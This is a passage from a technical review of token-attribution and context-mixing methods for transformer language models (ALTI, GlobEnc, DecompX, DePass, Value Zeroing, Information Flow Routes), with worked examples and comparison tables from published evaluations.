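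The shares also depend on how finely one splits the text. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the two pieces of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, but the whole word scores 6.38 when treated as a single part. If the same slope were used for every part, the pieces' scores would add up to the whole word's score, apart from the effect of how the biases are divided.

Yet the softmax did better in their tests. On a set of factual prompts with Llama 2 7B, removing the top 10% of tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% when the softmax ranked them and by 59.4% when a linear split like DecompX's did. The researchers acknowledge that the softmax rule is a heuristic. It may work because its shares stay between zero and one, while the large positive and negative shares from a linear split can grow from layer to layer.

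Keeping vectors also makes it possible to trace more than the final answer back to input tokens. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to detect untruthful content in a model's internal vectors, then used DePass to find the input tokens responsible. They gave Llama 2 7B a false statement before each question, which lowered its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for masking the tokens whose own vectors the classifier flagged. DePass did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

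### Working backwards from the output

Once the attention weights, divisors and slopes are fixed for a given text, the whole model is a linear map. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes one matrix for each input token. Each matrix depends on the entire text but multiplies only its own token's embedding, and the products add up to almost exactly the output vector. This extends the matrix $M_{i,j}$ from a single attention block to a complete model.

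Because the map is linear, we can also run the calculation backward. DecompX and DePass carry one vector per token forward at every position. To explain only one predicted word, we can instead start from the direction that raises that word's score and carry it backward, which takes one vector per position no matter how many tokens or components we want to score.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce computation time. Scoring a set of long question-answering texts with Llama 3.1 8B took 129 seconds, compared with 5,452 for DePass. The feed-forward networks in such models multiply two signals, a gate and a value, and the method gives half the credit to each. It also replaces the gate's activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, as DecompX does.

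Unlike DecompX, the method also assigns credit to the queries and keys, using a local linear approximation of the softmax. As a result, the scores no longer add up exactly to the predicted word's actual score. The normalized gap between their total and the actual score averaged 0.73 on 200 factual prompts, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input.

Jantsch and colleagues tested the scores by replacing token embeddings with zeros. They measured how much of the correct word's probability survived when only the top tokens remained, and subtracted how much survived when those tokens were removed. Higher totals are better:

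| Method | Factual prompts | Question answering | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

DePass scores below plain attention weights on all three tasks. Hong and colleagues found that it identified important tokens better than attention did on the same kind of factual prompts, but they tested other models, and they masked tokens instead of zeroing embeddings. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the set-up. Rollout does worse than chance on the factual prompts.

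Crediting queries, keys and gates as well as values seems to help. On the factual prompts, token scores were best when 50% to 70% of the credit went through the values and the rest through these other routes. For scoring heads and neurons, the best share for the values was only about 20%, so the researchers chose 50% as a compromise.

Other work replaces the feed-forward network's neurons with features that are easier to interpret. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a feed-forward network using only a few active features at a time. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) measures how strongly one such feature affects another in a later layer. It treats the normalization, attention and feed-forward nonlinearities as constants, so each connection is linear, much like a token's path through DecompX. But the features come from an imitation of the network, so they may not describe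 what the original network computes, even though the linear step is exact.

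## Decomposing blocks in decoder language models

In BERT's post-norm block, layer normalization divides all the token vectors at a position by the same number. Most decoder language models use a pre-norm design, which makes a single block easier to split, but this shared division still occurs elsewhere in the model.

### The pre-norm block

A pre-norm attention block computes

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j} + b_O, \qquad a_{i,j} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_j)\big),$$

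so the token vectors are simply $t_{i,j} = a_{i,j} + \mathbf{1}[i=j]\,x_i$. The sum stops at $i$ because these models hide later tokens. The normalization divides each $x_j$ by its own standard deviation before any mixing, so removing one token doesn't rescale the others within the block. It still changes the attention weights.

The residual connection adds $x_i$ without normalizing it. If every incoming vector doubled in length, the attention contribution would stay the same but the residual contribution would double. The context-mixing ratio therefore depends on the length of the residual vector.

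Two common features of recent models don't change the algebra. Llama-style models encode position by rotating queries and keys but not values, as the formulas in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) show, so position affects the split only through the attention weights. In grouped-query attention, several heads share a value matrix, so $W^h_V$ is the same for those heads.

The normalization needs splitting again when $x_j$ is itself a sum, for example of parts from different input tokens. Ferrando and colleagues (2023) hold $s(x_j)$ fixed, as in the post-norm split. One can then centre each part of $x_j$, divide it by $s(x_j)$ and apply the gain. The normalization's bias $\beta$ is grouped with the value bias, and each head distributes both across the tokens in proportion to their attention weights.

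The model also normalizes the last vector before computing the logits, the scores that a softmax turns into next-word probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues' formulas leave this step out and multiply the last vector directly by $U_w$, the output vector for word $w$. One can include it by replacing $U_w$ with $C\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,U_w$, where $C$ is the centring matrix and $\gamma$ is the gain, and dividing by the final standard deviation. The last vector is a sum of everything the earlier layers added, and the division scales every part of that sum equally, so only the gain can change how the parts rank.

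### Normalization without a mean

Llama and many later models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and subtracts nothing:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y) = \frac{y}{\mathrm{rms}(y)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(y) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k y_k^2}.$$

Under RMSNorm, each part $u$ of a sum $y$ becomes $u/\mathrm{rms}(y) \odot \gamma$. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so the decomposition does not need the centring matrix $C$ or a choice of which part to subtract the mean from.

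In the worked example, the parts $(3, 2, 0, -1)$, $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 2)$ add up to $(4, 4, 0, 0)$, whose root mean square is 2.83. Dividing each part by this value gives vectors of length 1.32, 0.71 and 0.87. Token 3 now ranks above token 2, although it ranked below it with layer normalization. RMSNorm keeps the component of token 3's vector along $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, so that component should count toward the token's contribution here.

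### Models that also normalize the attention's output

Some open-weight models normalize the attention's output as well, before the residual addition. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes this design, often called sandwich normalization, and Gemma 2 uses it too. With $a_i$ for the whole attention output, the token vectors become

$$t_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j}}{\mathrm{rms}(a_i)} \odot \gamma_{\text{out}} + \mathbf{1}[i=j]\,x_i .$$

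The attention parts share a divisor again, as in BERT, but the residual stays outside it.

Normalizing the attention's output changes what a length score can show. Suppose two other tokens add $(0.3, 0)$ and $(0, 0.4)$ to a position whose residual is $(3, 1)$. Without the output normalization, the context-mixing ratio is 0.14. With the normalization and a gain of 1, the attention's output grows from a length of 0.5 to 1.41, and the ratio rises to 0.31. The ratio would still be 0.31 if both token vectors were ten times shorter. The gain and the length of the residual determine how much the attention adds in total relative to the residual, and the token vectors determine only how that total is divided. In Trinity Large, the output gain starts at $1/\sqrt{L}$ for a model with $L$ layers (0.125 for 64 layers), and training can change it.

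It also complicates the idea that a head can contribute almost nothing by attending to tokens with short value vectors. One head can still do this while others produce a longer output. If all the heads did it, the normalization would scale their combined output back up, unless that output were exactly zero.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) splits contributions in Gemma 2 by the parts of the feed-forward network instead of by token. It adds a separate term for the rescaling by the output normalization, and the parts then match the network's actual contribution to within $5 \times 10^{-7}$. It also warns that in the standard code, `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the attention's output in Gemma 2 but the input to the feed-forward network in Llama and Qwen, so code that relies on the name could apply the wrong formula.

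### ALTI-Logit

In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues used the fact that a pre-norm model's last vector is the input embedding plus everything the layers added to score tokens by their effect on a particular next word. Let $t$ be the last position, $a^\ell_{t,j}$ the attention part from position $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $o^\ell_t$ the feed-forward network's output. Leaving out the biases,

$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x^0_t U_w + \sum_{\ell} o^\ell_t U_w + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j \le t} a^\ell_{t,j} U_w .$$

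Each term is a signed number that raises or lowers the logit. Summing the last terms over layers for a given $j$ gives a score called Logit, which treats the vector at position $j$ as if it still belonged entirely to token $j$.

ALTI-Logit corrects for mixing in earlier layers. It combines the ALTI shares of all layers below $\ell$ by rollout and uses the result to divide each position's contribution among the input tokens. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" accounts for half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its score is $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$.

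The method therefore uses signed vectors for the last step and unsigned shares for everything before it. If position 2 raises a logit by 10, every token mixed into position 2 gets a positive part of that 10, even a token whose own information lowered the logit. The method assigns each feed-forward term to the position that computed it and doesn't trace it back to tokens.

To explain why a model chose "has" over "have", one subtracts the scores for "have" from those for "has". Ferrando and colleagues tested this on sentences where grammar or repetition determines which earlier word matters. They ranked the tokens by score and averaged the inverse rank of the first decisive token, so 1 is perfect and always ranking it second gives 0.5. These are some of the results for GPT-2 small:

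| Decisive word | Deleting tokens | Gradient length | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name that determines a pronoun's gender | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| "This" or "these" just before a noun | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Subject, with another noun before the verb | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Verb that calls for a living agent ("hated by") | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
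| "Even", which rules out "ever" | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Name that the sentence should end with | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Tracing contributions back through the layers helps most when the decisive word is further from the prediction. When the word is right next to it, the simpler Logit score does better, perhaps because rollout attributes some of the neighbour's contribution to other tokens. Ferrando and colleagues' two methods beat the baselines on average but not on every test, although they conclude that the methods do so consistently. On "even", both do worse than a random order, and gradient length also beats them on the passive sentences. In GPT-2 XL, gradient length still beats both methods on these two tests.

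They also applied the logit score to translation models, where the same token vectors had already been scored in other ways. In a German-English model, matching source words to translated words gave an error rate of 41.4 with vector length, 38.8 with closeness to the output and 26.0 with the logit score. Targeting a specific output word seems to help more here than changing how one measures the vector's size or closeness.

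Arras and colleagues later found a mistake in the tests on naturally occurring sentences. The annotations treated the first subject in a sentence as the decisive word, even if it belonged to a different verb. With corrected annotations, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. They also extended ALTI-Logit to Llama 3.2, adding support for RMSNorm and grouped-query attention, and compared it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a logit backward through the network. Like ALTI-Logit but unlike AttnLRP, standard LRP holds attention weights fixed.

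| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Arras and colleagues can't explain why the order reverses between model families. In their Llama examples, ALTI-Logit gives a high score to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which pushes the subject down the ranking. This can't fully explain the reversal, because the subject was missing from the top two tokens in 31% of sentences in Llama 3.2 1B, so a token other than the first must often rank above it.

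### Information Flow Routes

ALTI-Logit produces one score per input token. Information Flow Routes, by Ferrando and Voita, instead finds the important paths through the model, and it scales to Llama 2 7B. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the vectors at each position after each attention block and each feed-forward network. The edges are the vectors added to form each node. An edge can be a residual connection, a feed-forward output, or a single head's contribution from a single token.

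Each edge's score is its ALTI closeness score divided by the total over all edges into the same node. The algorithm starts from the last vector at the position that makes the prediction and keeps the incoming edges whose scores exceed a threshold. It then moves to the nodes where those edges begin and repeats until it reaches the input. For example, with a threshold of 0.04 and incoming scores of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03, it keeps the first two edges and drops the third.

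Unlike ALTI, the method doesn't multiply scores across layers. It compares each edge only with the others that enter the same node. In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita apply the threshold to individual heads before adding up heads that read the same token. In principle, this could drop a token that many heads each read a little. If 32 heads each contributed 0.009, the token would supply 29% of the node, but each head's contribution would fall below a threshold of 0.01. Ferrando and Voita noticed no significant difference from this choice.

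The usual alternative is activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different text and measures how the prediction changes. Patching needs many runs and a carefully matched second text. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small that Chen and colleagues also used for UNPACK, Information Flow Routes took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated patching method. Information Flow Routes found mostly heads that patching had already identified, plus several active for almost every text. Subtracting the results for sentences with three different names removed these extra heads.

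Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching depends too much on the second text. In another task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier patching work compared such sentences with ones whose start year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads remained important for the "01" sentences, which makes sense because the model still has to avoid "00". Those heads became less important when the start year ended in "00".

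In Llama 2 7B, heads and feed-forward networks were scored on 1,000 sentences from web pages. Heads that mainly read the previous token and heads that combine the pieces of a split word were among the most important in their layers. Other heads mattered only for certain kinds of text. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on web pages.

Like ALTI's scores, the routes are the same for the predicted word and for any alternative. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used both patching and the route method. It chose the route method because it needs no matched texts, but found that it tends to pick up more generic components and larger circuits than patching does.

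### Causal masking favours early tokens

A decoder's first position can read only itself, so its row in any score matrix is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$. Whatever share reaches that position during rollout stays there. Take three tokens, with half of each row on the residual and half spread evenly over the tokens it can see:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.17 & 0.17 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

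Position 3 attends equally to tokens 1 and 2 in every layer, but their shares at that position are 32% and 24% after two layers, and 94% and 5% after 12. A high rollout score for an early token in a decoder is therefore weak evidence unless it exceeds what the mask alone would produce.

Masking also affects scores that summarize a token's influence on the rest of the text. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* adds up the attention a token receives from all later positions, while Cunningham and Muça Cirone average contributions over the positions that can attend to the token. In a text of 100 tokens, a token at position 10 that receives 2% of the attention from each of the 91 positions that can attend to it has a total of 1.82. A token at position 91 that receives 10% from each of 10 positions has a total of only 1.00, but its average is five times as high. The total measures how much attention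 a token receives overall, while the average is fairer for comparing tokens at different positions.

### First tokens with heavy attention

Scoring tokens by the length of their weighted value vectors only partly corrects for attention sinks, where the first token gets heavy attention but has a short value vector. Suppose the first token gets 80% of the attention and has a value vector of length 0.2, while 100 other tokens share the rest equally and have value vectors of length 1. The first token's weighted vector has length 0.16, and each of the others has length 0.002. The first token still has by far the highest score, even though the other tokens' weighted vectors could add up to a longer vector.

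Mudarisov and colleagues multiplied attention weights by value-vector lengths and recorded whether the largest product at each position came from the first token, the current token or any other token. In about 51% of heads in Gemma 7B and 60% in Llama 3.2 1B, the largest product came from the first token more often than from either other category. In most heads in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, it came most often from the "any other" category. That category pools all the remaining positions, so the first token may still be the most frequent single source in some of those heads.

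The first token's contribution also depends on the direction of its value vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that attention weights explain 8% of the variance in the first token's signed projection, while relative length and direction together explain 73%. They also show that a head's output is shortest when the first token gets much, but not all, of the attention.

As an example, suppose the first token has a value vector of length 0.2, and many other tokens have value vectors of length 1 and share the remaining attention evenly. Suppose also that the cosine similarity is −0.2 between the first token and the others and 0.2 among the others, which is close to the averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

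| Attention on the first token | Length of the head's output | First token's signed projection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.29 | −6% |
| 75% | 0.14 | 75% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 104% |

At 30%, the first token opposes the output, and ALTI would assign it a contribution of zero. At 75%, the other tokens' contributions largely cancel against the first token's, and it supplies most of the small output that remains. The first token can therefore have a large percentage share of a head's output even when the head adds almost nothing. It helps to report the output's length next to the shares and to list the first token separately from the words of the text.

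Excluding every heavily attended token would remove some that matter. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a token can dominate the output at many positions if its value vector is long. Ferrando and Voita found that in Llama 2 7B, the first full stop in a text often behaves like a second beginning-of-text token. In most layers, almost its entire score comes from the residual connection. This happens even when the full stop only marks an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

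### Residual vectors that grow with depth

*Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) notes that as residual vectors grow in pre-norm models, later layers also tend to write longer outputs. These outputs don't necessarily grow as fast as the residual. An attention output of length 2 makes up 17% of the combined length next to a residual of length 10, but only 2% next to one of length 100. Under a score computed within the block, the second output would appear much less important.

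If the two outputs point in the same direction, they directly add the same amount to a logit, because the final normalization divides both by the same number. ALTI-Logit's direct terms reflect this, while ALTI's shares and Information Flow Routes do not. The smaller share is still informative about what the next layer receives, since that layer first normalizes the whole residual vector.

The residual vector can be extremely long at the first position. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the length of this vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. An update of length 50 would then make up 1.4% of the combined length, so a score near zero may mostly reflect the size of the residual. The value vector can still be short, because layer normalization removes the residual vector's length before the value matrix is applied. In a version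 of the model retrained to work without layer normalization, the first position's residual vector stayed between about 300 and 500 in length. The first token still drew some extra attention, so a long residual vector can't fully explain the attention it receives.

### Designs that mix several earlier layers

Some newer designs replace the simple residual term. In *M3Former* (Han, Chai and colleagues, 2026), each block receives weighted mixtures of all earlier layers' vectors, with weights that depend on the token. The queries, keys, values and residual path each get their own mixture. Related designs include attention residuals and MUDDFormer.

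The block's output still splits into a sum over tokens if the mixing weights are held fixed, as the attention weights already are. The residual path's mixture replaces the residual term $x_i$, and the value vectors come from another mixture. Rollout needs a larger change because a block can now read directly from any earlier layer, so multiplying one matrix per layer no longer accounts for every path.

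## How the measures compare when tested side by side

GlobEnc, ALTI and the length score of Kobayashi and colleagues all start from the same split of the attention block. On the same model and texts, their results differ mostly because they turn the vectors into scores in different ways.

| | Length score (2021) | GlobEnc | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components included | Attention, first residual connection, first normalization | The same, plus the second residual connection and second normalization | Same as the length score |
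| Feed-forward network | Left out | Only through the second normalization's divisor | Left out |
| Score | Length of the token vector | Length after the second normalization | Output's L1 length minus the L1 distance to the output |
| Scores at a position sum to one | No | No | Yes |
| A vector that opposes the output | Counts in full | Counts in full | Counts as zero |
| Combining layers | None originally, rollout in later tests | Rollout | Rollout |

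### Deleting the highest-scoring tokens

Ferrando and colleagues ran their deletion tests on all three. Each cell below gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better). The model is BERT, and both gradient methods score each token by the length of its attribution vector.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
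| Length score with rollout | 0.134 / 0.180 | 0.148 / 0.115 | 0.082 / 0.057 | 0.273 / 0.152 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 / 0.080 | 0.197 / 0.056 | 0.081 / 0.104 | 0.279 / 0.149 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

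ALTI has the best result in every column. It also leads on SST-2 in RoBERTa and DistilBERT, but by a smaller margin, with comprehensiveness of 0.269 and 0.332, compared with 0.231 and 0.295 for the best gradient method.

The paper gives two values for ALTI's comprehensiveness on Yelp, 0.255 in the main comparison and 0.221 in the comparison of distance norms. Both are roughly twice GlobEnc's 0.118, so the ranking is the same with either value. But the discrepancy affects the paper's summary figure, a 58% average advantage over integrated gradients. That figure averages ALTI's advantage across the four BERT datasets, using the higher Yelp value. With the lower value the average is 51%, and without Yelp it is 35%. ALTI's lead in sufficiency disappears on Yelp, where a version of integrated gradients that averages the coordinates matches its 0.022.

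ALTI's lead over integrated gradients is smallest on verb agreement (0.057) and is 0.094 on both SST-2 and the much longer IMDB reviews. These results only partly support Ferrando and colleagues' suggestion that the methods differ little on short texts, where the important words are easy to find, and that ALTI stands out on longer ones.

The comparison doesn't include a random ranking. Removing up to half of a text often lowers the model's confidence no matter which words are removed, so it is hard to say whether attention rollout's 0.074 is better than chance.

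Modarressi and colleagues validated GlobEnc by its high correlation with saliency, which they measured as the length of gradient times input. If the two methods rank tokens similarly, they should do about equally well when the top tokens are deleted. Their comprehensiveness is similar on all four datasets, with GlobEnc slightly ahead on two and slightly behind on two. GlobEnc's middling deletion results are therefore compatible with its strong correlation with gradients, since it may closely approximate a method that also gets middling results.

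### Masking instead of deleting

When Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in the DecompX experiments, GlobEnc again scored close to gradient times input (0.307 and 0.310 on SST-2). ALTI did better than GlobEnc on all four tasks but worse than both gradient methods on MNLI and, by a smaller margin, on QNLI.

They also masked the lowest-scoring tokens, where a smaller drop in probability is better:

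| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.111 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.204 |
| Gradient times input | 0.088 | 0.164 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.062 | 0.203 | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| ALTI | 0.040 | 0.191 | 0.121 | 0.135 |
| DecompX | −0.001 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.035 |

Here ALTI beats integrated gradients on all four tasks, including MNLI and QNLI, where it lost before. On those two tasks, ALTI is therefore better at identifying words that matter little to the prediction than at finding the decisive ones. This may be because it ignores the classifier, so it can give a high rank to a word that matters only for a class the model didn't predict. MNLI has three classes, which gives more opportunities for this mistake than the two-class tasks in ALTI's original tests. The number of classes can't explain the earlier loss on QNLI, which has only two classes,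 but that loss was small.

### How Value Zeroing works

Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, proposed a different kind of score. Value Zeroing sets token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head of a layer, recomputes the layer's output at position $i$, and measures how far the output turns:

$$c_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\left(o_i,\; o_i^{\neg j}\right).$$

Here $o_i$ is the layer's normal output and $o_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without token $j$'s value vector. Dividing each score by the total for position $i$ gives each token's share. The method keeps the attention weights fixed but recomputes both normalizations and the feed-forward network. It avoids having to decide how to split a bias or an activation function, but a text of 128 tokens requires 128 recomputations per layer, and the scores don't split the output into parts.

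In the worked example, without the feed-forward network and the second normalization, the output at position 1 is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. Removing token 2's part leaves a sum of $(3, 3, 1, 1)$ before normalization, which normalizes to the same output. Removing token 3's part gives $(1.18, 0.78, -0.78, -1.18)$, a cosine distance of 0.019 from the original output. Zeroing token 1's value vector removes only its attention part and leaves the residual, which gives $(1.21, 0.73, -1.21, -0.73)$, a distance of 0.030.

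| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total length | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| ALTI | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.61 | 0 | 0.39 |

ALTI and Value Zeroing rank tokens 2 and 3 in opposite orders. Token 2's vector points the same way as the output, so its ALTI score is substantial, but its Value Zeroing score is zero because removing it leaves the output's direction unchanged. Token 3's vector opposes the output, so ALTI clips its score to zero, but its Value Zeroing score is positive because removing it changes the output's direction.

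Exact alignment like token 2's is an artefact of small numbers, but the contrast between ALTI and Value Zeroing probably matters in trained models too. In BERT, the residual connection supplies most of the attention block's output. A token from elsewhere in the text scores high on ALTI if its vector resembles the vector already at the position, and high on Value Zeroing if it changes that vector's direction.

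### Three tests on grammatical agreement

Mohebbi and colleagues evaluated the scores on their agreement sentences, where one known word, the cue, determines which form fits a gap. They used three tests:

- They measured what share of the score at the gap goes to the cue in each layer.
- They trained a classifier to read singular or plural from the gap's vector, to see whether a method gives the cue a high score in the layers where this information appears.
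- They combined the layers by rollout and correlated the resulting token scores with the effect of blanking out each token.

Value Zeroing did best overall. The whole-block length score did poorly on the cue's share, partly because the residual connection raises the gap's own score. Suppose that, for the attention alone, the cue's vector at the gap has length 0.4, the gap's own vector has length 0.2 and four other tokens have vectors of length 0.1 each. The cue's share is 40%. If adding the residual connection makes the gap's own vector 4.0 long, the total rises from 1.0 to 4.8 and the cue's share falls to 8%, below the 17% it would get from an even split over six tokens. The cue's vector is unchanged and still four times as long as each of the other four tokens' vectors.

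Value Zeroing avoids this because it never assigns the residual to any token. A long residual makes the output turn less whichever value vector is set to zero, but dividing by the total largely removes that effect. The shares therefore differ partly because the measures treat the residual differently. The length score correctly reflects that the block mostly preserves the vector at the gap, but that makes it a poor guide to which context word matters. To find that word, one can leave out the token's own score before computing shares, which in this example gives the cue 50%.

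The blank-out test is harder to dismiss, because a rank correlation depends on the order of the tokens and not on their shares. These are the correlations for BERT after rollout:

| Method | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Length score, whole block | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All of these look low, but in sentences like these a low number can hide a good result. If only the cue matters, the order of the remaining words is mostly noise. Suppose a method and the blank-out test both put the cue first, and their orders for the other words are unrelated. The expected rank correlation for $n$ tokens is then

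$$\frac{3}{n+1},$$

or 0.27 for a sentence of ten tokens. Value Zeroing's 0.26 is thus about what a method would get if it always found the cue in such a sentence and learned nothing about the other words. If it ranked the cue eighth out of ten, the expected correlation would be −0.15, close to the fine-tuned result for the length score. The actual rankings may be quite different, since many orderings give the same correlation. Reporting the cue's rank directly, as later tests of ALTI-Logit did, is easier to interpret.

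Value Zeroing may also have a built-in advantage here. It removes one token's value vector at a time, much as the blank-out test removes one token at a time, so its scores should agree with that test more readily than scores based on vector length do.

### DecompX's objections

Modarressi and colleagues criticize this evaluation because removing tokens one at a time misses how they work together. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either "great" or "amusing" may leave the predicted sentiment unchanged, so both words get low blank-out scores. They also object to the use of rollout. In their own masking tests on RoBERTa models fine-tuned for SST-2 and MNLI, Value Zeroing performed poorly once they combined its scores across layers. They acknowledge that the different set-up may have contributed, since the agreement tests had the model fill a gap.

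The objection about redundant words is a good reason not to use single-token blank-out on film reviews. It is weaker for the agreement sentences, where one word determines the answer and no other word provides the same information.

Value Zeroing seems to share the weakness, which could explain why it did well on agreement and badly on sentiment. Suppose a position's residual is $(0, 3)$ and one token adds $(2, 0)$. Removing that token changes the output's direction by a cosine distance of 0.168. If two tokens each add $(1, 0)$ instead, the output is the same, but removing either one changes its direction by only 0.035, so their combined score is 0.070. Two words that mean the same thing together get less than half the credit that one word would get for the same effect. ALTI and the length score have a much smaller penalty in this example, or none.

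If this explanation is right, Value Zeroing should do worse on reviews with many sentiment words than on reviews with only one. That would be easy to check on existing data.

### Speech models

Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied the agreement test to speech recognition in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. In French, "livre" and "livres" (book and books) sound the same, so a model that transcribes speech has to take the number from another word, such as "le" or "les". They selected 1,000 recordings in which all five of their models correctly transcribed both the homophone and the word that indicates its number.

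On average, a spoken word lasts 369 milliseconds and covers 19 of the short audio segments that the speech model's encoder treats as tokens. For Value Zeroing, the study therefore set the value vectors of all of a word's segments to zero together, then averaged the change over the target word's segments. It compared Value Zeroing with attention weights and with the length scores for the attention alone, but did not test the whole-block length score, GlobEnc or ALTI. Its version of the length score adds up the heads' separate lengths, so heads that cancel each other still count in full.

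Attention weights were nearly uniform and gave little information. The other two methods largely agreed, although Value Zeroing showed a stronger reliance on the cue in the decoder. In XLSR-53, a model with only an encoder, the cue's share peaked in the middle layers, especially 10, 12 and 15. The same architecture with random weights showed no such peaks. In Whisper, which has both an encoder and a decoder, the encoder used the spoken cue very little, and the decoder relied mainly on the cue it had already transcribed.

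Two checks support this account. First, a classifier could tell singular from plural using the target word's vector especially well around layer 10 of XLSR-53, where the mixing scores were also high. This check is not very informative for Whisper's decoder, where accuracy was very high even with random weights, probably because the target word's spelling reveals the number. Second, the researchers silenced the cue in the audio, which sharply reduced the encoder-only models' confidence in the target word but hardly affected Whisper's. Blanking out the written cue in Whisper's decoder did reduce its confidence.

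Value Zeroing and a simple length score agree closely. Neither assigns the residual connection to the target word, and both find the cue. Together with the text results, this suggests that much of the whole-block length score's failure on the cue's share comes from how it treats the residual, and less from its use of length. Mohebbi and colleagues note that each of their target words has a single cue, so the results don't show how the methods would handle several cues that agree or conflict.

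Methods ranked by tests on BERT may not rank the same way on newer decoder language models. Even between two decoders, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, the order of ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP reverses in the 2025 tests by Arras and colleagues.

### Explaining the conflicts

GlobEnc, ALTI, DecompX and Value Zeroing each came first in its own developers' tests, which is a reason for some suspicion, but the results are more consistent than this suggests. ALTI beat GlobEnc in all three comparisons that changed the input, which deleted tokens, masked them or blanked them out one by one. Two of the three came from groups promoting other methods.

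It is less clear whether GlobEnc improves on the length score. Including only the first normalization sharply lowers the length score's correlation with gradients, and adding the second raises it again. The second normalization has a much smaller effect in the deletion tests. It raised BERT's comprehensiveness by 0.04 to 0.06 on the three review datasets and lowered it by 0.02 on verb agreement. In RoBERTa on SST-2, it made almost no difference (0.168 without it and 0.161 with it).

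ALTI includes only the first normalization and still does well, even when it measures distance with the Euclidean (L2) norm that the length score uses. The token vectors, the normalization and the norm are then the same for both methods, so the most likely explanation is the use of distance from the output. When a token vector $t$ is short compared with the output $o$,

$$\|o\| - \|o - t\| \approx \|t\|\cos(t, o),$$

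so ALTI with the L2 norm is roughly the length score multiplied by the cosine similarity to the output. For token 3 in the worked example, the left side is −0.55 and the right side is −0.50.

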